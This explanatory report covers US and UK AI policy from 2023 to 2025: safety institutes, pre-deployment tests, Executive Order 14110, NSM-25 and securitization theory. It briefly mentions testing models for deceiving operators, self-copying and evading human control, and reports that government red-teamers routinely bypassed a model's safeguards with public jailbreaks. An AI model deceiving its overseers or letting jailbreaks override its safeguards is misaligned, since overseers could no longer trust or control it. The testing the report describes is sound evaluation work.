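# Signs of AI securitization in US and UK policy, 2024 to 2025

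## How did the US and UK oversee advanced AI in 2023 and 2024?

Between October 2024 and December 2025, the US and UK governments tied advanced artificial intelligence (AI) more closely to national security. They signed defence contracts with AI companies and renamed the public bodies that test AI models, and the US government bought a stake in a chipmaker. Securitization is the process by which governments come to treat an issue as a security threat that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. Whether these steps amount to securitization depends a good deal on how the two countries oversaw AI before then.

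In 2023 and 2024, the US and UK both had a form of civilian safety oversight, in which publicly accountable bodies outside the military and intelligence services handled testing, standards and rules for AI. This oversight was never purely civilian, because the testing drew on defence and intelligence expertise from the beginning, and the only compulsory part of the US system relied on a Cold War defence statute.

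### Frontier models and the case for testing them

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time, so a model can qualify one year and not the next. Governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 adopted much the same definition. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) includes general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, plus some narrower systems that could cause harm. The signatories worried about deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They wrote that part of the problem was that nobody fully understood what these models could do, which made their abilities hard to predict.

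Pre-deployment testing checks an advanced AI model for dangerous capabilities before its public release. A tester might check whether the model can deceive its operators, break into a computer system or help a novice with a biological weapon.

The immediate push for government oversight came from ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, called its release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that by late May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive was testifying to Congress and warning of human extinction.

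The UK Government also argued, more practically, that most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, with no common standard and no way for outsiders to verify the results. It added that only governments could run the tests that bear on national security, because those tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. Judging whether a chatbot's advice on a nerve agent would work, for example, requires knowing how to make one. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, made a similar argument in a July 2024 interview that appears in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). She called risks to national security and public safety "a pretty core government function".

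### Bletchley and the two institutes

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society came to Bletchley on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union backed the declaration. On the second day, ten countries and the EU, without China, met the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. They agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models, before and after release, against what the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) calls "critical national security, safety and societal risks". Under the same statement, governments would collaborate with others that have "aligned interests". The testing plan therefore already somewhat resembled an alliance, unlike the previous day's declaration.

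The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that several participants suggested voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Another suggestion was to presume some models dangerous until their developers had proved them safe, which would have created "gates" before release. The participants left these ideas for later summits in South Korea and France.

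What the UK did set up was an institute. The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) opened on 2 November 2023 and, as the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* explains, put an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, on a permanent footing. The Taskforce had begun with £100 million. The new institute sat in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry, and its stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It had three jobs: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. Its early evaluations were to cover four areas:

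- dual-use capabilities, meaning those that could help someone commit cybercrime or acquire weapons
- effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions
- the strength of a system's own safeguards
- loss of control, for instance a model that deceives its operators or copies itself

The US announced its counterpart in the same week. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) placed the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency better known for measurement science. US AISI's tasks were to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide test environments for researchers.

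Neither institute could stop a company from releasing a model. The UK Government wrote that its institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as "safe" and would have no responsibility for release decisions. Kelly told CSIS that the US institute was also "not a regulatory organization". Access to models depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. On 29 August 2024, US AISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes these memoranda of understanding as not legally binding.

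Both countries' work included security from the start. UK AISI's founding paper includes "AI safety and security" in the institute's scope and has a short section headed "National security", under which the institute would draw on the expertise of the defence and national security community. Kelly told CSIS that her staff were drawing on the defence and intelligence community for cyber expertise, and on the energy, health and homeland security departments for expertise on biological risks.

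This became more formal in November 2024, when US AISI began chairing the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Although the chair was a civilian standards body, the members listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and ten of the Energy Department's laboratories, and the taskforce's subjects included "conventional military capabilities". NIST presented the taskforce as a way of carrying out NSM-25, the National Security Memorandum on AI that President Joe Biden had signed on 24 October 2024.

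### What a test found, and what followed from it

The two institutes ran their first joint pre-deployment test in autumn 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes how the test worked. Staff asked the model questions and marked its answers. They also tested it as an agent, giving it software tools and a task to complete within a limited number of steps. Scientific experts watched it work, and machine-learning experts tried to "jailbreak" it by wording requests so that it would answer when it should refuse. The institutes compared the model with the previous Sonnet and two OpenAI models.

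On most measures the new model was somewhat better than the older ones, or about level with them.

| What the institutes tested | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges (US AISI) | 32.5% solved | 35% solved |
| Apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks (UK AISI) | 36% solved | 29% solved |
| Improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the best human improvement (US AISI) | 57% | 48% |
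| Software engineering tasks (UK AISI) | 66% solved | 64% solved |
| General reasoning tasks (UK AISI) | 47% solved | 35% solved |

The gap on the public cybersecurity challenges was one challenge out of 40, and the institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. They called all their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

The safeguards did worse. US AISI bypassed them in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, and UK AISI found that it could bypass them routinely. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024. Other companies' models had the same weakness, and the institutes noted that a developer may have other protections in place, so the release was not necessarily improper. Under this arrangement, the government could examine a model and give advice, but the company decided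 what to do.

The public saw most of the test results, but even at the height of the "safety" period, UK AISI did not publish its findings on biology. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a second joint evaluation, of OpenAI's o1 model, that December.

### Executive Order 14110 and its legal basis

The American system did have one compulsory element. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Its full text is in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Most of the order concerned civilian matters such as workers' rights, discrimination, privacy and consumer protection. Section 4.2 was different. It obliged companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showed an intent to develop one, to keep the federal government informed about:

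- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), and how they protected those
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for a system's flaws and dangerous behaviour

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model with such abilities counted even if it had safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests.

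Since nobody can measure "serious risk" before a model exists, the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department could set a better measure. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also applied to owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would take 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the 10^26 threshold.

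Section 4.2 only required companies to report, so a company that reported alarming test results could still release the model. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told an interviewer that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to "meet that bar" (Carrier Management, 2024), but Section 4.2 set no safety standard for release.

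Biden used the Defense Production Act to require the reports. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could get private industry to produce what the military needed. Presidents have since extended its use to a pipeline, synthetic fuels, ventilators and baby formula. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) describes using the act to oversee companies for national security as routine.

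Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that Biden went beyond what the law allows. In her reading, the Act exists to secure the supply of tangible goods in a crisis, whereas section 4.2 required information about a danger that was still speculative. She has a point about the Act's history, but her case is weaker on the reporting duty itself because, as she acknowledges, the Act also lets the president require reports for studies of industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that put the duty into practice, relied on that tradition of industry studies. After a pilot survey, it proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) presents the rule as an extension of the bureau's long-running surveys of the defence industrial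 base. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the rule would help to "bolster our national defense".

Another part of section 4.2 used an actual emergency power, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, based on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that dated from 2015. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. By the end of January 2024, the department had drafted that rule and was already using the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

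### New governments, and Paris

Both governments that had built this system then lost power. Labour, under Keir Starmer, replaced Rishi Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024 and kept the institute. Donald Trump returned to the White House on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 the same day, through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required three White House advisers, including the national security adviser, to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

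The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty, but US AISI and its voluntary agreements with the companies survived. Trump's first move on AI therefore removed the part of the system that relied most on defence law, which is hard to describe as securitization.

The break with the Bletchley approach became public in February 2025, when the US and the UK both refused to sign the closing declaration on inclusive AI and international governance at France's AI Action Summit in Paris. They gave different reasons, according to Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. The Americans objected to excessive regulation, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. Many observers suspected that the language about inclusion alone would have put the administration off. The British government cited concerns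 about "global governance" and national security.

Of the two refusals, only the British one was based even partly on security. Meyer reads it as part of a British effort to align with Trump. That may be right, but Kraus gives reasons not to attribute the whole change of mood to Trump. France had started planning a summit focused on opportunity well before the US election, and industry lobbying and the fear of missing out were already pushing governments in the same direction.

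The table below lists the main events from NSM-25 to the end of 2025, including Trump's December order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2024 | Biden signs NSM-25, the National Security Memorandum on AI |
| 19 November 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI publish their first joint pre-deployment test |
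| 20 November 2024 | US AISI announces the TRAINS Taskforce |
| December 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI publish their joint test of OpenAI's o1 |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office and revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 |
| February 2025 | The US and the UK decline to sign the Paris summit declaration |
| February 2025 | The UK renames its institute the AI Security Institute |
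| June 2025 | The US renames its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| June and July 2025 | The Pentagon awards contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI |
| July 2025 | The US Senate removes a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill |
| August 2025 | The US government takes a stake in the chipmaker Intel |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers |
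| November 2025 | Trump launches the Genesis Mission, an AI programme at the national laboratories |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365, on state AI laws |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI developers |

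## What does it mean to securitize a technology, and how can one tell?

The word "security" was already common in British and American AI policy in 2023, so its appearance in a later document is weak evidence of securitization, which has a more specific meaning in political science. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gave the theory its standard form. Scholars often call their approach the Copenhagen School.

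### How a claim of threat becomes policy

Suppose a minister tells parliament that a rival state's AI could shut down the country's power grid within a year, and asks for the power to take over private data centres. In the theory's terms, the minister is the securitizing actor, who presents the issue as a matter of security. The country is the referent object, the thing the minister says needs protection. The rival's AI is the existential threat, a danger to the referent object's survival. Taking over the data centres is the extraordinary measure, which normal political rules would not allow. Parliament is the audience, which can accept or reject the minister's argument.

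A minister who gives an alarming speech about AI has made only a securitizing move until parliament accepts that AI is a threat. Buzan and his co-authors held that securitization happens "only if and when the audience accepts it as such" (quoted in the survey article *‘Securitization’ revisited*). The minister remains bound by the ordinary rules unless the audience permits an exception, for example to build data centres.

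A technology can be securitized whether or not the threat is real. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) points out that successful securitization only means somebody portrayed the danger persuasively. Evidence that a government had securitized AI would therefore not show that it had exaggerated the danger.

The audience was a fairly late addition to securitization theory. Wæver's earlier chapter, *Securitization and Desecuritization*, treated "security" as a speech act, an utterance that does something, like a promise or a bet. By using the word, a state's representative claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block" a development. Wæver also wrote that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so", which gives the audience very little role. He worried that people in power could always try to securitize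 an issue to gain control of it. The Copenhagen School generally preferred desecuritization, which means moving an issue from security handling back to ordinary politics or commerce.

Even after 1998, critics complained that nobody had explained how to recognise acceptance. One proposal is to look for a change in policy, but policies change by degrees, and it is hard to say how much change is enough. There may also be several audiences. *‘Securitization’ revisited* describes Roe's study of Tony Blair's decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Blair failed to win the moral support of the British public, but he got the formal support of Parliament, and that was enough to go to war.

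In the US, formal support for a security measure may come from a law passed decades earlier. Biden used the Defense Production Act to require AI developers to report to the government, but Congress had granted that power long before it could have considered AI. This makes it harder to tell whether the audience accepted the claim that AI is a security issue.

### What officials do without saying so

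Some scholars, sometimes called the Paris School, focus less on speeches than on routines. In their view, police officers, border guards and intelligence officers can turn something into a security matter through databases, procedures and shared habits of thought, without any dramatic announcement. Bigo, for example, found that such professionals had grouped migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking together, which crowded out other ways of seeing migration. Basaran found that states had used ordinary laws to create waiting zones inside airports, which look like exceptional places. *‘Securitization’ revisited* concludes from her work that exceptional measures cannot be the test of whether securitization has occurred.

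That is a serious problem for the strict version of the theory, but the looser version has a problem too. If routine contact with security agencies is enough to count as securitization, then the US AI Safety Institute was securitizing AI when it drew on intelligence officials for cyber expertise in 2024, and so is almost every government body that deals with computers. It seems better to examine speech and practice separately, and to be cautious when only one of them has changed.

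Another reason for caution is that, according to the same survey, research on securitization has mostly looked at cases where it succeeded. Anyone who looks for securitization in AI policy will find some evidence of it, so it helps to decide beforehand what would count as evidence against it.

### Risks without enemies, and humanity as the thing to protect

Governments often discuss security without naming an enemy. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, distinguishes threats, which directly cause harm, from risks, which are conditions that make harm possible. For example, a hostile army is a threat, but living on a flood plain is a risk, and the sensible response to it is long-term precaution rather than an emergency decree.

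Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use a version of this distinction that they adapt from work by Rhinard and colleagues on climate policy:

| | Threat-based securitization | Risk-based securitization | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speakers describe | A direct danger to the survival of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something that government can measure and adjust |
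| What they call for | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The best balance with other goods |
| What this justifies | Secrecy and unconstrained action | Precaution and safety margins | Trade-offs |

Corry would object to the middle heading, because he argued that the politics of risk is distinct from securitization, not a type of it. The disagreement affects how we date AI securitization in the US. If risk-based securitization is a kind of securitization, the US had begun securitizing AI by the time of Executive Order 14110, and what came later could only be a change of kind or degree. If Corry is right, the order was not securitization, which would have to start later or not at all. His position is more useful here, because a category that includes both safety margins and emergency powers does little to distinguish them. "Risk-based securitization"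 is still a convenient name for the politics of risk, provided that nobody treats it as proof of securitization proper.

Treating distant risks as security matters is milder than securitizing a threat, but Hobson and Corry (2023) warn in *Existential security* that it could lead to wider securitization than anybody wanted, because a threat may pass but there are always more risks. Their example is Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they read as leading to surveillance of the whole planet to stop anybody from developing a catastrophic technology.

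AI also raises the question of scale. In macrosecuritization, the referent object is humanity as a whole. Buzan and Waever (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, say this is unusual because states find it easy to present each other as threats, and it is hard to find an audience for anything larger. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, Sears similarly concluded in his 2023 doctoral thesis on existential threats to humanity that past attempts at macrosecuritization failed mainly because rival great powers tend to put national power and security first. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) finds that no attempt has yet succeeded for nuclear weapons or climate change.

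Measures taken for national security can still serve global security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that makes AI companies protect their model weights so that China can't copy them. The motive is rivalry, but the measure also keeps the models away from terrorists, which benefits everyone. In their view, problems arise when states care more about beating a rival to powerful AI than about the dangers of the technology.

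### What the language of official documents shows

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tested these ideas on 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press. They labelled passages using a list of 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

"Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 uses, compared with 1,135 for "risk" and 383 for "threat". The codes also formed clusters. "Regulation" appeared 66 times with "risk" but once with "adversary", while "militarization" appeared 18 times with "adversary". The texts therefore used two vocabularies, and which one a text used depended a good deal on who wrote it. The clearest contrast is between Biden's 2023 order and a report by the National Security Commission on AI, a body that advised the president and Congress.

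| Share of all codings in the document | Biden's order (2023) | Commission's report |
|---|---|---|
| "Militarization" | 1.60% | 10.67% |
| "Regulation" | 20.32% | 3.34% |

Militarization was more than six times as prominent in the commission's report as in the order, while regulation was about six times as prominent in the order. The commission's report, which the study cites as the 2019 interim report, also mentioned China 696 times. The figure for "militarization" was higher still, at 43.7%, in a 2020 Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security. Two of the 25 texts, including a 2024 State Department statement, had no securitizing language.

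Some of this is unsurprising, since a commission on national security will write about the military and an executive order has to include instructions for agencies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that an institution's mandate shapes its language. Most of the threat-based documents came from Trump's first term, but they call the evidence that the president matters inconclusive because one of his orders, from 2020, was closer to the language of risk.

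The study covers only twenty-five texts, none of them British, and the journal received it in November 2024, before most of the events at issue here. It is therefore best read as a picture of the starting point. It also shows how much a count of words can miss. The study says that a duty to report on model training could easily be part of normal politics, as similar duties are in aviation and pharmaceuticals. That is true of the duty, but the percentages barely reflect its basis in a defence statute.

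A second study covers later documents. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the US, the EU and China from 2023 to 2025. Their software moved a "window" of 15 terms along each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. They scored each pair with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = log2[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log2 P(x, y)

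P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they always appear together.

In the EU texts, the closest neighbour of "safety" was "health", at 0.517. In the Chinese texts, where *anquan* means both safety and security, it was "stability", at 0.242. In the American texts it was "robustness", at 0.383, followed by "reliability". Guo and Zhang conclude that American policy treats safety as an engineering property, defined by how well a system works under stress.

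The American result is weaker than it looks, because it may rest on a single use of "robustness". "Safety" appears in 280 windows, "robustness" in 15, and both in 14. The published scores imply roughly 2,000 windows in total, so the two words would share about two by chance, and the pair scores high because they share 14. But the window slides along the text, so each use of a word is counted in about 15 consecutive windows, and one use of "robustness" would be enough to produce its count of 15. "Reliability" also has a count of 15. The EU finding is much firmer, because "safety" and "health" share 715 windows there.

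The wider list of American terms is more informative. It includes privacy, discrimination, employment and education, but nothing about the military or adversaries. That counts somewhat against the idea that American policy as a whole had adopted the language of threat. But the result depends on which documents Guo and Zhang included, and they don't list them all. "Automated system" is the most frequent American term, with 209 uses against 25 for "security", which suggests that the collection leans towards civil rights and consumer protection. Guo and Zhang also assume that governments have securitized AI and study how agencies then turn the threat into routine administration, so their work can't settle whether securitization happened.

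### Five tests

Language is an uncertain guide, so it makes sense to also look at what governments do. The theory and its critics together suggest five tests.

| Test | Counts for securitization | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Framing: who or what do officials say is under threat? | An enemy endangers the nation, and normal procedure is too slow | Harm to consumers, workers or rights, or risks with no enemy |
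| Authority: which agency decides? | Defence or intelligence agencies take over decisions from civilian bodies | Civilian bodies decide, perhaps with advice from security agencies |
| Secrecy: what do officials classify? | Test results, rules or contracts that they would once have published | Nothing new, or only narrow technical details |
| Exceptional legal powers: does the government use them? | It uses emergency or wartime powers, or bypasses the legislature | It passes ordinary laws, or relies on contracts and voluntary agreements |
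| Money or ownership: who pays, and who owns? | Defence budgets pay, or the state takes a stake for security reasons | Private investors and customers pay, or the state invests for commercial reasons |

Framing is the easiest test of securitization to apply, but also the easiest to misread. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes a method for scoring policies from 0 to 100 on various themes. The US defence authorisation act scored 60.21 on national security and 52.69 on "safety and security", and the EU's AI Act scored almost exactly the reverse. But 20 policies that the researchers had picked as models of "safety and security" scored slightly higher on average for national security (54.7) than for their own theme (53.3), partly because cybersecurity counts towards both scores. A change of vocabulary alone is therefore weak evidence of securitization, and shows at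 most a securitizing move.

The test of authority is who has the final say. It comes from Wæver's concern about control and the Paris School's interest in who handles an issue day to day. For example, an intelligence agency that lends an expert to a civilian tester has not taken over the decision.

Threat-based securitization justifies secrecy, but secrecy may also make securitization easier. *High vs. Low AGI*, a 2025 paper on the geopolitics of advanced AI, argues that people put up little resistance to claims of threat when they have no experience of their own to judge them by. It reasons that if states move the most advanced work into classified programmes, they create the conditions in which securitization succeeds. The UK AI Safety Institute was already withholding its findings on biology in 2024, so only an increase in secrecy since then would count as a sign of securitization.

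Exceptional legal powers are the closest of the five to the 1998 definition, and the strongest evidence would be a government using them to override a legislature. But Basaran's airports show that ordinary law can do exceptional things, so the test should not require such powers. Governments can also use exceptional powers without securitizing anything, as the US did when it used the Defense Production Act for baby formula. A power is stronger evidence if it is new or if the government has to stretch it.

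The money and ownership test has the weakest link to the original theory, which barely covers budgets. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that threat-based securitization can shift resources from other priorities to strategic interests. But governments also buy technology because it is useful, and shares to support an industry, so this test needs backing from at least one of the others.

None of the five directly measures the audience's consent. That requires checking whether the people who could have refused, such as legislators, judges and the companies themselves, did so.

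### A trial run: encryption in the 1990s

Encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, went through a similar dispute a generation earlier. *Regulating Contested Reality*, published in Technology's Stories, recounts how academics and businesses became interested in encryption in the 1970s, and how the National Security Agency (NSA) and later the FBI sought authority to control its spread. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad.

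In the early 1990s AT&T was preparing to sell a $1,295 device that would encrypt ordinary phone calls. The NSA was alarmed and took the matter to Bill Clinton's incoming administration. This led in 1993 to the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls but let investigators with legal authority listen in. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators could combine the halves to decrypt calls.

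Officials' framing of encryption is good evidence of securitization, because they said that unbreakable encryption would leave the country exposed to criminals, terrorists and spies. Authority and secrecy also support that reading, since the NSA, an intelligence agency, designed the Clipper chip and classified its algorithm, which most outside experts therefore could not check. The legal evidence is mixed. Export licences were compulsory and rested on arms-control law, but that law already existed, and Clipper itself was voluntary. Spending is only weak evidence of securitization, because although the government planned to buy Clipper phones to start a market, private companies kept developing and selling their own encryption.

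The audience rejected the attempt to securitize encryption, although the evidence up to this point would probably suggest that it had succeeded. Technology companies, cryptographers and civil liberties groups fought the chip, and hardly anyone outside government bought it. The export rules, which the government could keep without anybody's fresh consent, lasted longer, and desecuritization took most of a decade. Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department in 1996, and in 2000 the department let companies export most of it after a technical review.

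The securitization of encryption was not permanent. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple help it unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, then dropped the case once it had found another way in. *Clipper Meets Apple vs. FBI* (Schulze, 2017) compares this dispute with the 1990s dispute over the Clipper chip, treating both as attempts to present encryption as a security threat. By 2016, however, the FBI was relying on a general statute from 1789 and asking a judge in open court, where Apple could argue back.

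## What did the October 2024 US National Security Memorandum on AI do?

In NSM-25, President Biden told federal agencies how to protect the American AI industry from foreign rivals, test advanced models for dangers, and use AI in military and intelligence work. He had promised the memorandum a year earlier, in Executive Order 14110.

That order had required AI companies to report to the government, but the memorandum gave instructions to officials. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, counts more than 80 compulsory assignments to agencies and finds that the provisions on safety and testing placed no duties on private companies. He also points out that a president can revoke such a memorandum without asking Congress. NSM-25 is therefore limited as evidence of securitization, because Biden did not need Congress or any company to accept his case. It is good evidence of how his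 officials saw AI but very weak evidence that anybody else agreed.

### Three objectives and an unnamed rival

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has three objectives:

- to lead the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- to use powerful AI for national security, with appropriate safeguards
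- to build a stable and responsible system of international AI governance

Biden wrote that the government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" if it does not move with "responsible speed", and that this would harm both American security and human rights abroad. Shaw reports that the officials who designed the memorandum took inspiration from the contest with the Soviet Union over nuclear and space technology.

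However, the public text never names China, and many of the dangers it describes don't involve an adversary. Biden listed nine risks that agencies should manage in their own use of AI, including accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy and poor performance. Only one, deliberate manipulation and misuse, depends on an adversary. On the test of framing, then, NSM-25 mixes the language of threat and risk.

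Biden also used the phrase "national security" to justify some fairly ordinary policies. He declared it a national security priority to help foreigners with advanced AI skills enter and work in the US, and told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use every available legal authority to attract them. He was using the security label to let more people in, whereas Bigo had found security professionals treating migration as a danger.

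### Who would test which dangers

Section 3.3 of the memorandum divided the testing of frontier models between civilian and security agencies. US AISI would be the government's main contact for developers and would lead voluntary, unclassified testing before and after release. Other agencies would run classified tests in their own fields. The most important of these agencies were the NSA and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

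| Who would do the work | Dangers | Type of testing | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, models acting autonomously | Unclassified | Test at least two frontier models before release by 22 April 2025 (180 days) |
| NSA | Offensive cyber operations | Classified | Build the capability by 21 February 2025 (120 days) |
| NNSA | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Classified and unclassified | Seek to build the capability by 21 February 2025 (120 days) |
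| Energy Department, Homeland Security and US AISI | Chemical and biological weapons | Classified | Write a plan for future tests by 22 May 2025 (210 days) |

The split reflects the fact that some tests, above all the nuclear ones, require secret knowledge. Biden told the NNSA to set up facilities that could handle classified information, with automated tests, an interface for human red-teamers and a quick, lawful way to bring in companies' models. The NNSA would test models as they were, and sometimes after fine-tuning, extra training that can bring out abilities the original model doesn't show. It would have 30 days after receiving a frontier model to finish an initial evaluation.

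Much of this arrangement counts against securitization. Any agency that tested an AI system for safety had to send US AISI the results within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm the public, US AISI was responsible for telling the developer. Its unclassified tests were also supposed to cover, "as appropriate", risks to privacy, free expression and civil rights, whereas an intelligence agency that had taken over AI testing would be unlikely to test for discrimination.

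Other provisions brought US AISI closer to the security agencies. It had to report its findings to the president at least once a year through the national security adviser. It had no say over AI that the government might use for national security, because the agencies that wanted to use a system would evaluate it themselves. The memorandum also had a classified annex that covered, among other things, countering adversaries' use of AI.

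The reporting line matters least of the three. The Energy Department and several others had to report through the same adviser, and receiving a summary is different from controlling what a tester may do. The exclusion from the government's own uses is more serious, since it left the most secretive users of AI to check their own use. But US AISI had never had that job, so Biden was confirming an existing boundary. The annex is the clearest evidence of securitization, though it is hard to weigh because the public can't read it.

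### Which deadlines did agencies meet?

Biden signed NSM-25 with 88 days left in office. The tasks with a 90-day deadline were due two days after Trump's inauguration, and the main testing deadlines were later. What agencies achieved therefore depended partly on what the new administration chose to continue.

US AISI started quickly, testing OpenAI's o1 with its British counterpart before the company released the model on 5 December 2024. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 solved 45% of the 40 public cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. It solved every challenge that any other model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. On UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks, o1 scored 36%, below the best comparison model's 46%. The testers had to work around faults in how o1 used software tools, so a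 better-adapted version might have scored higher.

Experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with US AISI's cyber tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with its biology tests. This is roughly the arrangement the memorandum described, with security officials advising and a civilian body running the tests and publishing the findings.

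US AISI published tests of two models, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which arguably met the memorandum's target of two. But the upgraded Sonnet came out on 22 October 2024, two days before Biden signed the memorandum, so on a strict reading only o1 counts. The target also depended on companies' cooperation, and Biden asked US AISI only to "pursue" the tests, so it would have been difficult for US AISI to fail outright.

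Within about a month of the memorandum, US AISI had set up the TRAINS Taskforce and, according to Hunton's *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had issued guidance on acquiring and using foundation models.

According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the NNSA had been red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024, before the memorandum, to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. The pilot would continue until February 2025 with a newer model, and Anthropic did not disclose the results.

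The nuclear work continued after Biden left office and eventually produced a public result as well as a secret report. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs over a year of testing, and Anthropic used it to improve its safeguards by building a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the classifier was 96% accurate in testing and that Anthropic had begun using it on some of Claude's traffic by August 2025.

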